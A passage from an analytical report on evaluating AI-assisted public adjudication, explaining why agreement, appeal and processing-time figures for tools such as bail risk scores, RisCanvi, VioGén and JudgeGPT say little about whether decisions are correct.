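# Measuring the quality of AI-assisted public decisions: what agreement, appeal and speed figures leave out

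## The decisions, the tools and the figures agencies report

Adjudication means deciding an individual's case under legal rules, in a court or an agency. Judges adjudicate when they decide whether someone under arrest stays in jail until trial, as do caseworkers who grant or refuse asylum and reviewers who decide whether a public insurer will pay for an operation. Officials make large numbers of these decisions, often with a backlog, and many now use software that scores, sorts or summarizes the file before they decide.

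It is hard to tell whether the software leads to better decisions. Agencies tend to report how often officials agree with the tool, how few people appeal and how fast cases close, which are easier to count. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, mapped 45 tools in use or in development in administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. Policy there treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but the review found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether the oversight works.

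### Tools that decide and tools that advise

Some software decides cases without an official. For example, a benefits system may automatically stop a payment when someone's recorded income crosses a threshold. An advisory tool gives a recommendation to an official, who makes the decision. In this report, a recommendation is any output the official sees before deciding, whether a score, a category, a summary or a draft. Officials can depart from the recommendation, and much of the case for advisory tools depends on them doing so when the tool is wrong.

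The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring instrument used at bail hearings in US courts, turns nine facts about a defendant's age, current case and record into scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. According to *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024), pretrial staff then look up the scores in a locally written grid that matches them to levels of supervision, and make a recommendation to the judge, who need not follow it.

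An asylum caseworker may get a summary instead. Interview transcripts can run past 50 pages, and the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has piloted a tool that condenses them with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool as an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision. A summary proposes no outcome for the caseworker to agree or disagree with, but it can still influence the decision by leaving out information.

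Medical coverage is harder to classify. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private contractors screen requests to cover certain treatments. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) that contractors should use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians to check each request against the coverage rules. A clinician must review a request before the contractor refuses it for failing those rules, but CMS sets no separate requirement for a clinician to review approvals. The same software could therefore come close to deciding easy approvals while only advising on refusals.

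### Agreement, appeals and speed

An adoption metric is a figure that shows a tool is in use and work is being processed. Three of these metrics are common.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation, and the override rate is the share in which it differs. In Washington, DC, the Pretrial Services Agency (PSA, not to be confused with the Public Safety Assessment) advises judges on release conditions. Its *Key Performance Indicators* describes this advice as based on a validated risk assessment. PSA (2026) reports a "judicial concurrence rate", the percentage of initial release orders that match its recommendations. The target is 68–72%, and the results for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 were 84, 76, 69, 75 and 83%. The rate was above the target range in four of the five years, but the figure alone doesn't show whether that is good.

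An agreement figure may also measure agreement with something other than the tool's score. Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 cases in a large county in the south-eastern United States and found that judges' decisions matched the recommendations of pretrial staff in 53% of them. The staff advised detention in 78% of cases, although the grid they were reading contains no recommendation to detain. The 53% therefore measures agreement with people who had seen the score rather than with the score itself.

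The appeal rate is the share of decisions that somebody challenges. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that a higher body reverses or sends back. If people appeal 50 decisions out of 1,000 and win 20 of those appeals, the appeal rate is 5% and the overturn rate is 40%. Both differ from the error rate, which is the share of all 1,000 decisions that are wrong by some stated standard, whether or not anyone challenges them.

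Agencies measure processing time between different start and end points. One common measure runs from the arrival of a request to the decision on it. Another covers a single task. In the asylum pilot, for example, the Home Office compared the minutes that caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript with and without the summary. A caseworker can spend less time reading without the applicant getting a decision any sooner.

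Agencies like these figures because they are easy to produce. A case-management system already holds the recommendation, the decision, the dates and any appeal, so an analyst can calculate all three metrics for every case in an afternoon, at almost no cost. Finding out whether the decisions were right means paying experienced people to review the files again, and then resolving their disagreements. Regulators ask for the same kind of figures. A federal rule required many US health insurers to post figures on their coverage decisions for the first time by the end of March 2026, as Becker's noted in *Payers' prior authorization denial rates go public*. According to JD Supra, the required figures include the percentages of requests approved, denied and approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a decision.

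Agencies tend to cite speed first when asked how well a tool is working. In March 2026 the Home Office was asked in Parliament to assess the merits of using AI on asylum applications, and the minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, cited the minutes saved per case. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress complained that CMS had quoted them turnaround times for WISeR but had released no comprehensive data on the programme.

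### Two officials with the same agreement rate

In each case, the tool is right or wrong, and the official follows or overrides it. When the choice is between two outcomes, such as release or detention, that gives four possibilities.

| | Official follows | Official overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | Correct decision | New error |
| **Tool wrong** | Tool's error stands | Error corrected |

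An agreement rate is calculated from the total of the left-hand column, without separating the rows, which can hide large differences between officials. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and two officials each review all 1,000 and override the tool 50 times. Official A overrides it only where it is wrong, while Official B overrides it 5 times where it is wrong and 45 times where it is right.

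| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, official follows | 900 | 855 |
| Tool right, official overrides | 0 | 45 |
| Tool wrong, official follows | 50 | 95 |
| Tool wrong, official overrides | 50 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 140 |

Both officials agree with the tool 95% of the time, but B makes nearly three times as many mistakes as A. B also does worse than no oversight, because following every recommendation would have left 100 errors.

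Let $W$ be the number of cases in which the tool is wrong, $C$ the number of overrides that correct an error and $H$ the number that do harm. The number of wrong decisions is then $W - C + H$, and the agreement rate in $N$ cases is $1 - (C + H)/N$. The agreement rate depends on the total number of overrides, so it is a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions, which depends on the difference between $C$ and $H$. With 100 tool errors and 50 overrides, the number of wrong decisions can be anywhere from 50 to 150. Overrides reduce that number only if more than half of them correct an error.

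B overrides 5 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones, which is 5% of each group. Reversing 50 recommendations chosen at random would, on average, give the same result. B is exercising discretion, but B's overrides are unrelated to where the tool goes wrong. The two officials differ in oversight quality, which is how well an official corrects a tool's errors while leaving its correct outputs alone.

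### Deference and automation bias

An official who follows a recommendation may have read the file, weighed it and come to the same conclusion, or may have glanced at the screen and signed. The second is deference, which means following a recommendation without a check that would have caught an error in it. When the tool is right, both leave identical records.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence, is one possible cause of deference. The two forms call for different remedies, because an official who reads a contrary document and discounts it has a different problem from one who never opens it. Deference can also occur without bias. An official with eight minutes per file may know that the tool makes mistakes but have no time to look for them.

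Following a tool is not always a failing either. Suppose again that the tool is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, that an official working alone would be wrong in 200, and that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree in 260 cases, with the official right in 80 and the tool right in 180. Overriding the tool at every disagreement would result in 200 errors, while always following it would result in 100. If the official cannot tell the 80 cases from the 180, following the tool is the better policy.

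Information the tool lacks can justify an override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, make this point with a simple model. The tool uses only recorded facts, such as age and charges. The judge sees those facts and also things that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse. But the judge also picks up noise, meaning cues such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue that seem to matter but predict little or nothing. Whether human discretion improves on the tool depends on whether the judge is responding to the extra information or to the noise.

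### Outcomes that the decision itself hides

Filling in the two-by-two table requires knowing when the tool was right, but in bail cases some of that evidence is missing because of the judge's decision. If the judge releases a defendant, it is possible to see later whether the person came to court and whether the police made a new arrest, but if the judge detains the defendant, there is no way to observe what would have happened after release. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

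The gap can be large. In the county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, judges detained 3,336 of the 8,486 defendants, or 39%. In 2,984 of those cases the judge was following a recommendation to detain, so they count towards the agreement rate, but nobody can know whether those defendants would have turned up if released. The gap is also lopsided, because a judge who releases somebody against advice can look wrong within a week, while a judge who follows a mistaken recommendation to detain will see no sign of the mistake.

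Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why it can be wrong to fix this problem by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Suppose 20% of released defendants with a certain score miss court. The true figure for detained defendants with that score would be higher than 20% if judges detained them because they had credible plans to flee, but about the same if judges were reacting to a surly manner that predicts nothing, and the records would look alike in both cases.

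Researchers can partly overcome this problem. In a 2018 study that the review discusses at length, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used a court system's random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the people whom only lenient judges released indicate how some of the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. This comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about them.

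Even the visible outcomes are imperfect. Arrest records miss unreported crime and depend on how heavily the police patrol a place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

### Does it predict, does it beat the official, does it help?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review around separating three questions that people often confuse when they argue about these tools: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the official, and whether officials decide better when they have it. Answering yes to one does not answer the others. A tool can predict well but still do worse than judges, or it can predict better than judges without changing their decisions because they ignore it.

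The tools predict outcomes with some success. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to fail than to one who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time.

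Studies comparing algorithms with judges have reached different results. Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm from past bail cases, and their simulations suggested that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. They also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, which suggests room for improvement. But when Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without it, the recommendations had the higher error rate and were needlessly harsh about cash bail. These findings are compatible because Kleinberg's team tested an algorithm they had made for a study, while Ben-Michael's team tested a points system that courts actually use. The Kleinberg results are therefore the wrong evidence for an agency to cite in support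 of buying a system like the Public Safety Assessment.

An agency most needs to know whether the tool improves the official's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found lower rates of incarceration and reoffending where courts used such instruments, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The first randomised field trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, found no significant difference in judges' errors, even though judges with access to the recommendations followed them about 70% of the time.

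Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on these tools. Judges often override them, and in a study of sentencing in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over the years. This is decent evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping, but weaker evidence about deference in the cases where judges did follow the tool. Frequent overriding also doesn't prove that judges override well, as Official B shows. The studies cover only a handful of instruments, nearly all of them American and most of them simple points systems. The reviewers chose risk assessment because a missed court date gives a fairly clear test of a prediction, and they left out tools that summarise documents. Their finding on over-reliance is therefore little evidence about how a caseworker would use a machine-written summary of an asylum interview.

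## What an agreement rate shows

An official's decision can match a tool's recommendation for at least five reasons. The official might have decided the same way without the tool, or the tool might have drawn attention to something that rightly changed the official's mind. The official might have deferred to the tool, or might have disagreed but gone along to avoid the work or the blame of an override. Or the official might have settled on an outcome beforehand and filled in the tool's form to get it. All five count equally toward the agreement rate, and telling them apart takes data that a case-management system often doesn't hold.

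| Reason for the match | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The official would have decided the same way anyway | Decisions in cases where the official has not seen the recommendation |
| The tool rightly changed the official's mind | The official's view before and after seeing the recommendation, and a reliable answer to check both against |
| The official deferred | Records of which documents the official opened, and responses to known errors |
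| The official avoided the effort or blame of an override | Override rates before and after a change in the paperwork, or in who answers for mistakes |
| The official adjusted the inputs | The form's edit history, and a second person's scoring of the same case |

### Agreement without influence

Officials and tools often rely on the same facts. A history of missed court dates raises a defendant's risk score, and it would also worry a judge who had never heard of the score. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, cites earlier research in which probation officers completed risk assessments as required but rarely used the scores when managing cases. Their decisions could still often match the scores. In the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could measure this kind of agreement because they had the scores even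 for cases in which the judge did not.

An easier method is to ask officials for a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, used this method with a version of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would be back in prison within two years, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Their predictions moved towards the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate, although many of the gains were not statistically significant. So at least some of the new agreement came from participants who were right to change their predictions.

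However, a provisional decision may understate how well an official would do without the tool. Participants who knew that help was coming made less accurate first predictions than a control group that got no help, perhaps because they put in less effort.

### Adjusting the inputs

Portela and colleagues also held focus groups, where some professionals who use RisCanvi said they "compensate" for a high value on one item by entering lower values on others, so that the final score matches what they think is right for that prisoner. These professionals have overruled the tool before it produces a score, but the record shows agreement.

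Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found similar behaviour in US pretrial agencies after interviewing 74 people and visiting eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the risk tool must justify the decision to the court in writing. Officers also told Riley about informal ways of changing the inputs or the result, some of which left no digital trace. Some of this is ordinary interpretation. For example, the Virginia form counts defendants as employed if they work 20 hours a week, and one officer counted any job that filled the hours, whether or not the person paid tax on the income. But a rule that makes formal overrides laborious could also lead officers who disagree with the tool to change what they enter on the form instead, which would raise the agreement rate while making the scores less reliable.

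An evaluator can check for this by having a second person score a sample of files without seeing the original scores. A cluster of cases just to one side of a cut-off would also be suspicious.

### Lowering the cost of being wrong

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the official any new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges set bail by phone after a short conversation with a pretrial officer. Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether a risk tool had rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change. Albright could compare the two groups before and after the law, in about 131,000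 cases, to see how adding a recommendation to the risk rating affected judges' decisions.

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of that increase might have come from the scores themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30–40% more likely in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The rate also rose by about 15 points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

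Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. Let $p$ be the probability that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and $m$ the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let $q$ be the probability that a defendant who is asked for money stays in jail, and $d$ the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge will require money when $pm > qd$, or equivalently when

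$$p > \frac{qd}{m}.$$

If the judge can cite a recommendation after something goes wrong, the blame $m$ falls and the threshold rises. Halving $m$ doubles the highest risk the judge will accept, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

The data fit this account, but Albright did not observe the costs directly. Judges may also have changed their decisions because they learned from the law what the legislature wanted. Avoiding effort is a less likely explanation, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", on the phone. Agreement in Kentucky also partly reflects acceptance of a policy. The legislature set the cut-off so that 90% of cases were recommended for release without money bail, at a time when judges were granting it in only 32%. The same scores would have supported a much stricter cut-off.

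The incentive to follow the tool can also favour harsh decisions. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials who override a risk tool must justify themselves in writing and will bear the blame alone if someone gets hurt, while those who follow it can blame a bad outcome on the protocol. The argument is plausible, though the paper does not measure these incentives. An interface that makes rejecting a recommendation harder than accepting it would add to the pressure to follow the tool.

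### Low agreement in New York City

New York City's Release Assessment scores defendants from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend court. It recommends release on recognizance (on a promise to return, with no bail or supervision), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants.

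| Charge | Judges followed a recommendation for release on recognizance | Judges followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges are too strict, at least in felony cases. Their best evidence comes from a recent validation study, in which 96% of released people with the top score of 25 attended every court date. Yet judges granted release on recognizance to only 39% of people with that score who faced a violent felony charge. Under New York law, judges must base these decisions on what it takes to bring the defendant back to court and cannot detain people as a danger to the public. By that standard, many of the overrides look unnecessary.

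That evidence isn't conclusive, because of the selective-labels problem. The attendance figures cover only people who were released, some of whom may have been under supervision or had bail money at stake. The tool also leaves out factors that the law requires judges to consider, such as a history of using or possessing firearms. This may partly explain why judges followed only 11% of recommendations for release on recognizance when the charge was a violent felony involving a weapon. But the figure could be the same if the judges' real concern was public safety.

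Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges looked at the tool's advice. The 83% agreement in misdemeanour cases could be largely coincidence, and the 30% agreement in violent felony cases does not necessarily mean that judges considered the recommendation and rejected it.

### Near-total acceptance in Spain, and a Polish tool that left little choice

RisCanvi, which informs decisions on parole and temporary leave from Catalan prisons, is at the other extreme. Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, gave two different figures for it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that the final rating matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual's *RisCanvi* (2021) reports him as saying that professionals change the result in only 1% of cases. Both figures are estimates he gave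 to journalists, so it is safer to conclude only that overrides were rare. Professionals may also have disagreed with the tool more often than they overrode it, because of the practice of "compensating" between items.

A later audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), used data on people whom researchers followed from their release from prison in 2015 until 2020. RisCanvi's full version had given a low or medium rating to 72% of those who later returned to prison for a violent crime, and a high rating to 10% of those who did not. At least one rating in ten was therefore wrong in hindsight, whatever the proportion of people who returned for a violent crime. If professionals changed between 1% and 5% of ratings, they could have corrected at most half of those errors. This is a harsh test, since a medium rating may well have been reasonable for someone who later reoffended, and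 nobody could have foreseen every case. Still, it shows that near-perfect accuracy cannot explain why professionals accepted almost every rating.

People disagree about how good RisCanvi is. Desmarais (2024) reported that another audit, by the company Eticas, found "substantial deficiencies" in its reliability. The Catalan justice department told the newspaper Ara that the audit it had commissioned found a "robust predictive capacity", comparable to that of similar tools abroad. As of February 2025, the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year.

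VioGén, which Spanish police use to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, has a similar acceptance rate. According to ABC News, officers can override the score but accept it 95% of the time. Of the women registered in the system, 274 have been killed, and dozens of them had a rating of low or no risk. An evaluator can't tell from the 95% figure how often officers accepted the rating in those cases, or how often they raised a low rating for someone who turned out to be in danger.

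Poland's job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 that left staff with less to decide. According to GISWatch, it scored each answer from a computer-based interview and placed the unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff had to fit people into preset answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. In a system like this, staff use most of their discretion in choosing the answers, and they could accept almost every profile whether the tool was good or bad. The government withdrew the tool after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found that it breached data protection standards on procedural grounds.

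### The case for treating agreement as success

There is a reasonable argument that agencies should want high agreement when researchers have validated a tool and found that it predicts better than the officials who use it. Such a tool can improve decisions only if officials follow it, so unnecessary overrides waste some of the benefit. Overrides can also make decisions less consistent and less fair. In New York, the tool recommended release on recognizance for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white defendants facing violent felony charges (78%, 78% and 77%), but judges followed that advice for 26%, 32% and 43% of them respectively. On this view, frequent overrides suggest that the agency has introduced the tool badly, perhaps with too little training. Some evidence supports the argument. For example, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human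 Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Goh and colleagues stop short of asking for full agreement, because judges may have information that the tool lacks. They found no official or scientific standard for what counts as high agreement and used their own rule of thumb, which treats anything below 50% as low and anything above 80% as high. Washington's Pretrial Services Agency uses a target range, which is more demanding in one respect because agreement can also be too high.

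An agency persuaded by the argument might cap the share of cases in which officials may override the tool. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and Officials A and B each overrode it 50 times, so both would meet a cap of 5%. If the agency then pressed them to stop overriding it altogether, Official B's mistakes would fall from 140 to 100, but Official A's would rise from 50 to 100.

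A ceiling limits both the harm and the good that officials can do. In this example, the number of wrong decisions must lie between 80 and 120 with a 2% ceiling, but could be anywhere from 0 to 300 with a 20% ceiling. A low ceiling is sensible if an agency has good evidence that its officials override badly, as the judges did in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But if the ceiling is below the tool's error rate, some errors will stand however skilled the officials are.

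### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would occur even if decisions had nothing to do with recommendations. If a tool recommends release in 90% of cases and a judge releases 90% of defendants at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. $p_e$ is the share of recommendations in each category times the share of decisions in the same category, added up over all categories. In the example above, that is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance and negative when it is worse than chance.

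The New York figures show why the adjustment matters. In an illustrative set of 1,000 misdemeanour cases, the tool recommends release on recognizance in 900 and recommends against it in 100. At the rates in the table above, judges would follow 747 of the 900 recommendations for release and 75 of the 100 against, an agreement rate of 82%. But they would grant release on recognizance in 772 cases overall, so chance would produce agreement of about 72%, and kappa is only 0.37. With the same assumed split, the violent felony figures give an agreement rate of 37% and a kappa of 0.07, which means judges would agree with the tool only slightly more often than by chance.

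Correcting for chance agreement makes less difference when nearly all of the tool's results are accepted. HIIG reports that 2%, 65% and 33% of unemployed people in Poland fell into the three profiles. Someone who assigned profiles at random in those proportions would match the tool 53% of the time, so 99% acceptance would give a kappa of about 0.98.

Kappa's larger limitation is that it doesn't measure whether anyone was right. Suppose the tool in the two-officials example recommends release in 700 cases and detention in 300, and that A and B each override 25 recommendations of each kind. Both then have a kappa of 0.88, although A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 140. Kappa also doesn't separate the tool's influence from shared information. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance if the decisions were unrelated, but a judge who ignores the tool and reads the same criminal record will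 agree with it more often than that. A high kappa is compatible with any of the five reasons for a match.

### Breakdowns to request

An agency that publishes a single agreement rate can usually break it down with little extra work, and an evaluator should ask for four breakdowns.

The most useful breakdown is by the direction of the recommendation. In violent felony cases, New York judges followed 96% of recommendations against release on recognizance but only 30% of recommendations for it. A combined figure would not show that when judges departed from the tool, they were almost always stricter. For VioGén, the equivalent is how often officers raise a score and how often they lower it. The evaluator should also ask which cases the agency left out. Goh and colleagues could not measure agreement in the 4% of cases where the tool advised judges to consider all options. If a tool gave such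 advice in 40% of cases, the agreement rate would cover a much smaller share of decisions.

An average agreement rate of 90% could mean that every official overrides one case in ten, or that most never override and a few do so constantly. Figures for individual officials show which. An official with no overrides in several hundred cases may be deferring to the AI, which warrants a closer look. Comparisons between officials are fair only if they get similar cases, ideally by random assignment, and if each has handled enough cases that chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

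Evaluators should also break agreement down by group, such as race, sex or nationality, within each direction. In New York, the rate at which judges followed a recommendation for release on recognizance in violent felony cases differed by 17 percentage points between white and Black defendants. The gap shrank to 9 points when Goh and colleagues controlled for other factors, including criminal history and housing. The tool had already taken criminal history and living situation into account, so judges were in effect counting them twice. Evaluators should ask for the raw gap, which shows what happened to people, along with the adjusted gap, which helps to explain it.

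Finally, the agency should provide figures for each office over time. Across New York City, agreement with recommendations for release on recognizance in violent felony cases went from 31% in 2021 to 30% in 2023. Over the same period it fell from 38% to 27% in Queens and rose from 26% to 35% in Staten Island. A sudden change in agreement may have nothing to do with how carefully officials read their files, as happened with the Kentucky law, so the evaluator also needs the dates of any changes to the tool, the form, the law or the rules for recording an override.

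## What an appeal rate shows

When an official makes a wrong decision with the help of a tool, an appeal may be the only realistic chance of correcting it. The appeal rate depends on how many decisions are wrong, but also on how willing and able people are to challenge decisions. A low or falling rate is therefore not enough to show that the tool is working well.

### From a wrong decision to a correction

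An appeal corrects a wrong refusal only if the person learns of the decision, suspects that it is wrong and has a legal right to appeal. The person must also have the time and money to appeal, be able to cope with the stress, and win.

Even if only a moderate share of people drop out at each step, appeals correct few errors. Suppose 80% of people with a wrong refusal get a letter they can understand, half of those suspect an error, half of those have a right to appeal, and half of those can afford to use it. Only 10% of wrong refusals then lead to an appeal. If the appeal body reverses 80% of the refusals it reviews, it corrects 8% of all wrong refusals.

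A tool can make the early steps harder. For example, an asylum applicant may not know that their caseworker relied on a summary, or that the summary left out part of the interview.

Some people also appeal against refusals that were right. Let $e$ be the error rate, and let $a_{\text{wrong}}$ and $a_{\text{right}}$ be the chances that somebody appeals against a wrong decision and a right one. Then

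$$\text{appeal rate} = e \times a_{\text{wrong}} + (1 - e) \times a_{\text{right}}.$$

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals, 2,000 of them wrong, and people appeal against 10% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones. The table compares this starting point with two changes that would each reduce appeals.

| | Starting point | Errors halve | Readiness to appeal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
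| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 160 | 180 | 80 |
| All appeals | 360 | 280 | 180 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 1,800 | 900 | 1,900 |

Halving the errors reduces appeals by 22%, while halving people's readiness to appeal reduces them by 50% without correcting any errors. An agency could accidentally cause the larger drop by shortening the deadline or sending a more confusing letter. Clearer letters could increase appeals even if decisions were no worse than before.

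Appeals also miss most mistakes in the applicant's favour, because people rarely challenge a decision that gives them what they asked for. If a tool made officials too generous, the appeal rate would probably fall.

### Appeals in the JudgeGPT experiment

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment in Pakistan that measured what happened to appeals after judges got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes, and cites the passages it finds. Judges used it mainly for legal research and for writing and editing text.

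The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures and exercises on using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training with access | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

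Targeted training led judges to each send about 212 more prompts than those in the control group, while judges with access and only the general course each sent about 25 more.

The court records give totals for each district, not for each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare appeals between the three groups. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges they had assigned to JudgeGPT with targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024, and compared how results changed in districts with higher and lower shares. A one-standard-deviation (20 percentage point) increase in the share was associated with 6.3% more resolved cases in 2024, or about 1,848 more in an average district. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average of 19.35.

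Courts resolved more cases, so the number of appeals would still have gone up. At these rates, a district that used to resolve 29,200 cases with about 565 appeals would now resolve about 31,050 with 596.

The fall in the rate is uncertain. It was significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions of the analysis, and it was not significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. The evidence against a rise is stronger. In the version with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard error runs from a fall of about 0.36 appeals per 1,000 to a rise of about 0.02. If litigants were as ready to appeal as before and the mix of cases was the same, this would be good evidence that JudgeGPT did not make decisions noticeably worse.

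Both assumptions are open to doubt. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong, and litigants appeal against 10% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. That gives 19 appeals per 1,000 decisions, close to the Pakistani average. If the error rate rose to 11% but litigants appealed against only 9% of wrong decisions, the appeal rate would fall slightly, to 18.8 per 1,000. An AI assistant that made judgments clearer and better organised could easily make litigants a little less ready to challenge them.

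The mix of cases may also have changed. If judges used the time they saved to clear simple cases, which people are less likely to appeal, the appeal rate would fall even if the quality of decisions stayed the same. If the extra 1,848 cases led to 17 appeals per 1,000 instead of 19, that small difference alone would account for the fall.

The researchers randomised the judges who had volunteered, but a district's share of treated judges also depends on how many volunteered there. Districts with more volunteers may differ in other ways, although those with higher and lower shares of treated judges looked similar at the start. The records end about nine months after the first wave of training, so they may miss appeals against decisions from late 2024. They include appeals within the district courts but not those to the High Courts. Mehmood and colleagues say it may be several years before they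 can usefully measure reversals, so it is too early to know whether appeals against these decisions succeed more often than before.

### Comparing the judgments themselves

Mehmood and colleagues also assessed the quality of about 4,000 written judgments that judges had submitted through the courses. A GPT model compared judgments by the same judge from before and after the training, without being told which was which. It chose the better one on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. The model chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group.

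To check the model's choices, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs, also blind. Their combined assessment agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model therefore seems about as consistent with the lawyers as they are with each other, although all of them often disagree.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of better judgments. The comparison covers only 259 judges, the improvement is significant only at the 10% level, and a more robust test of the two JudgeGPT groups together did not detect an effect. The researchers found no clear change in the length or readability of judgments. They estimated that citations fell by about three per judgment, compared with an average of seven in the control group, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

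A well-written judgment can be wrong. Someone who compares two judgments can assess their reasoning, but would need the evidence in each case to know whether the judge got the facts right. This matters because about a fifth of prompts asked JudgeGPT for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge. An evaluator would need someone to decide a sample of those cases again to find out whether the judges reached the right result.

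### WISeR and the cost of appealing

The WISeR trial in Medicare makes appeals expensive. It applies to treatments such as epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in the trial's six states received at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. An attempt to repeal the trial failed in the Senate in July 2026.

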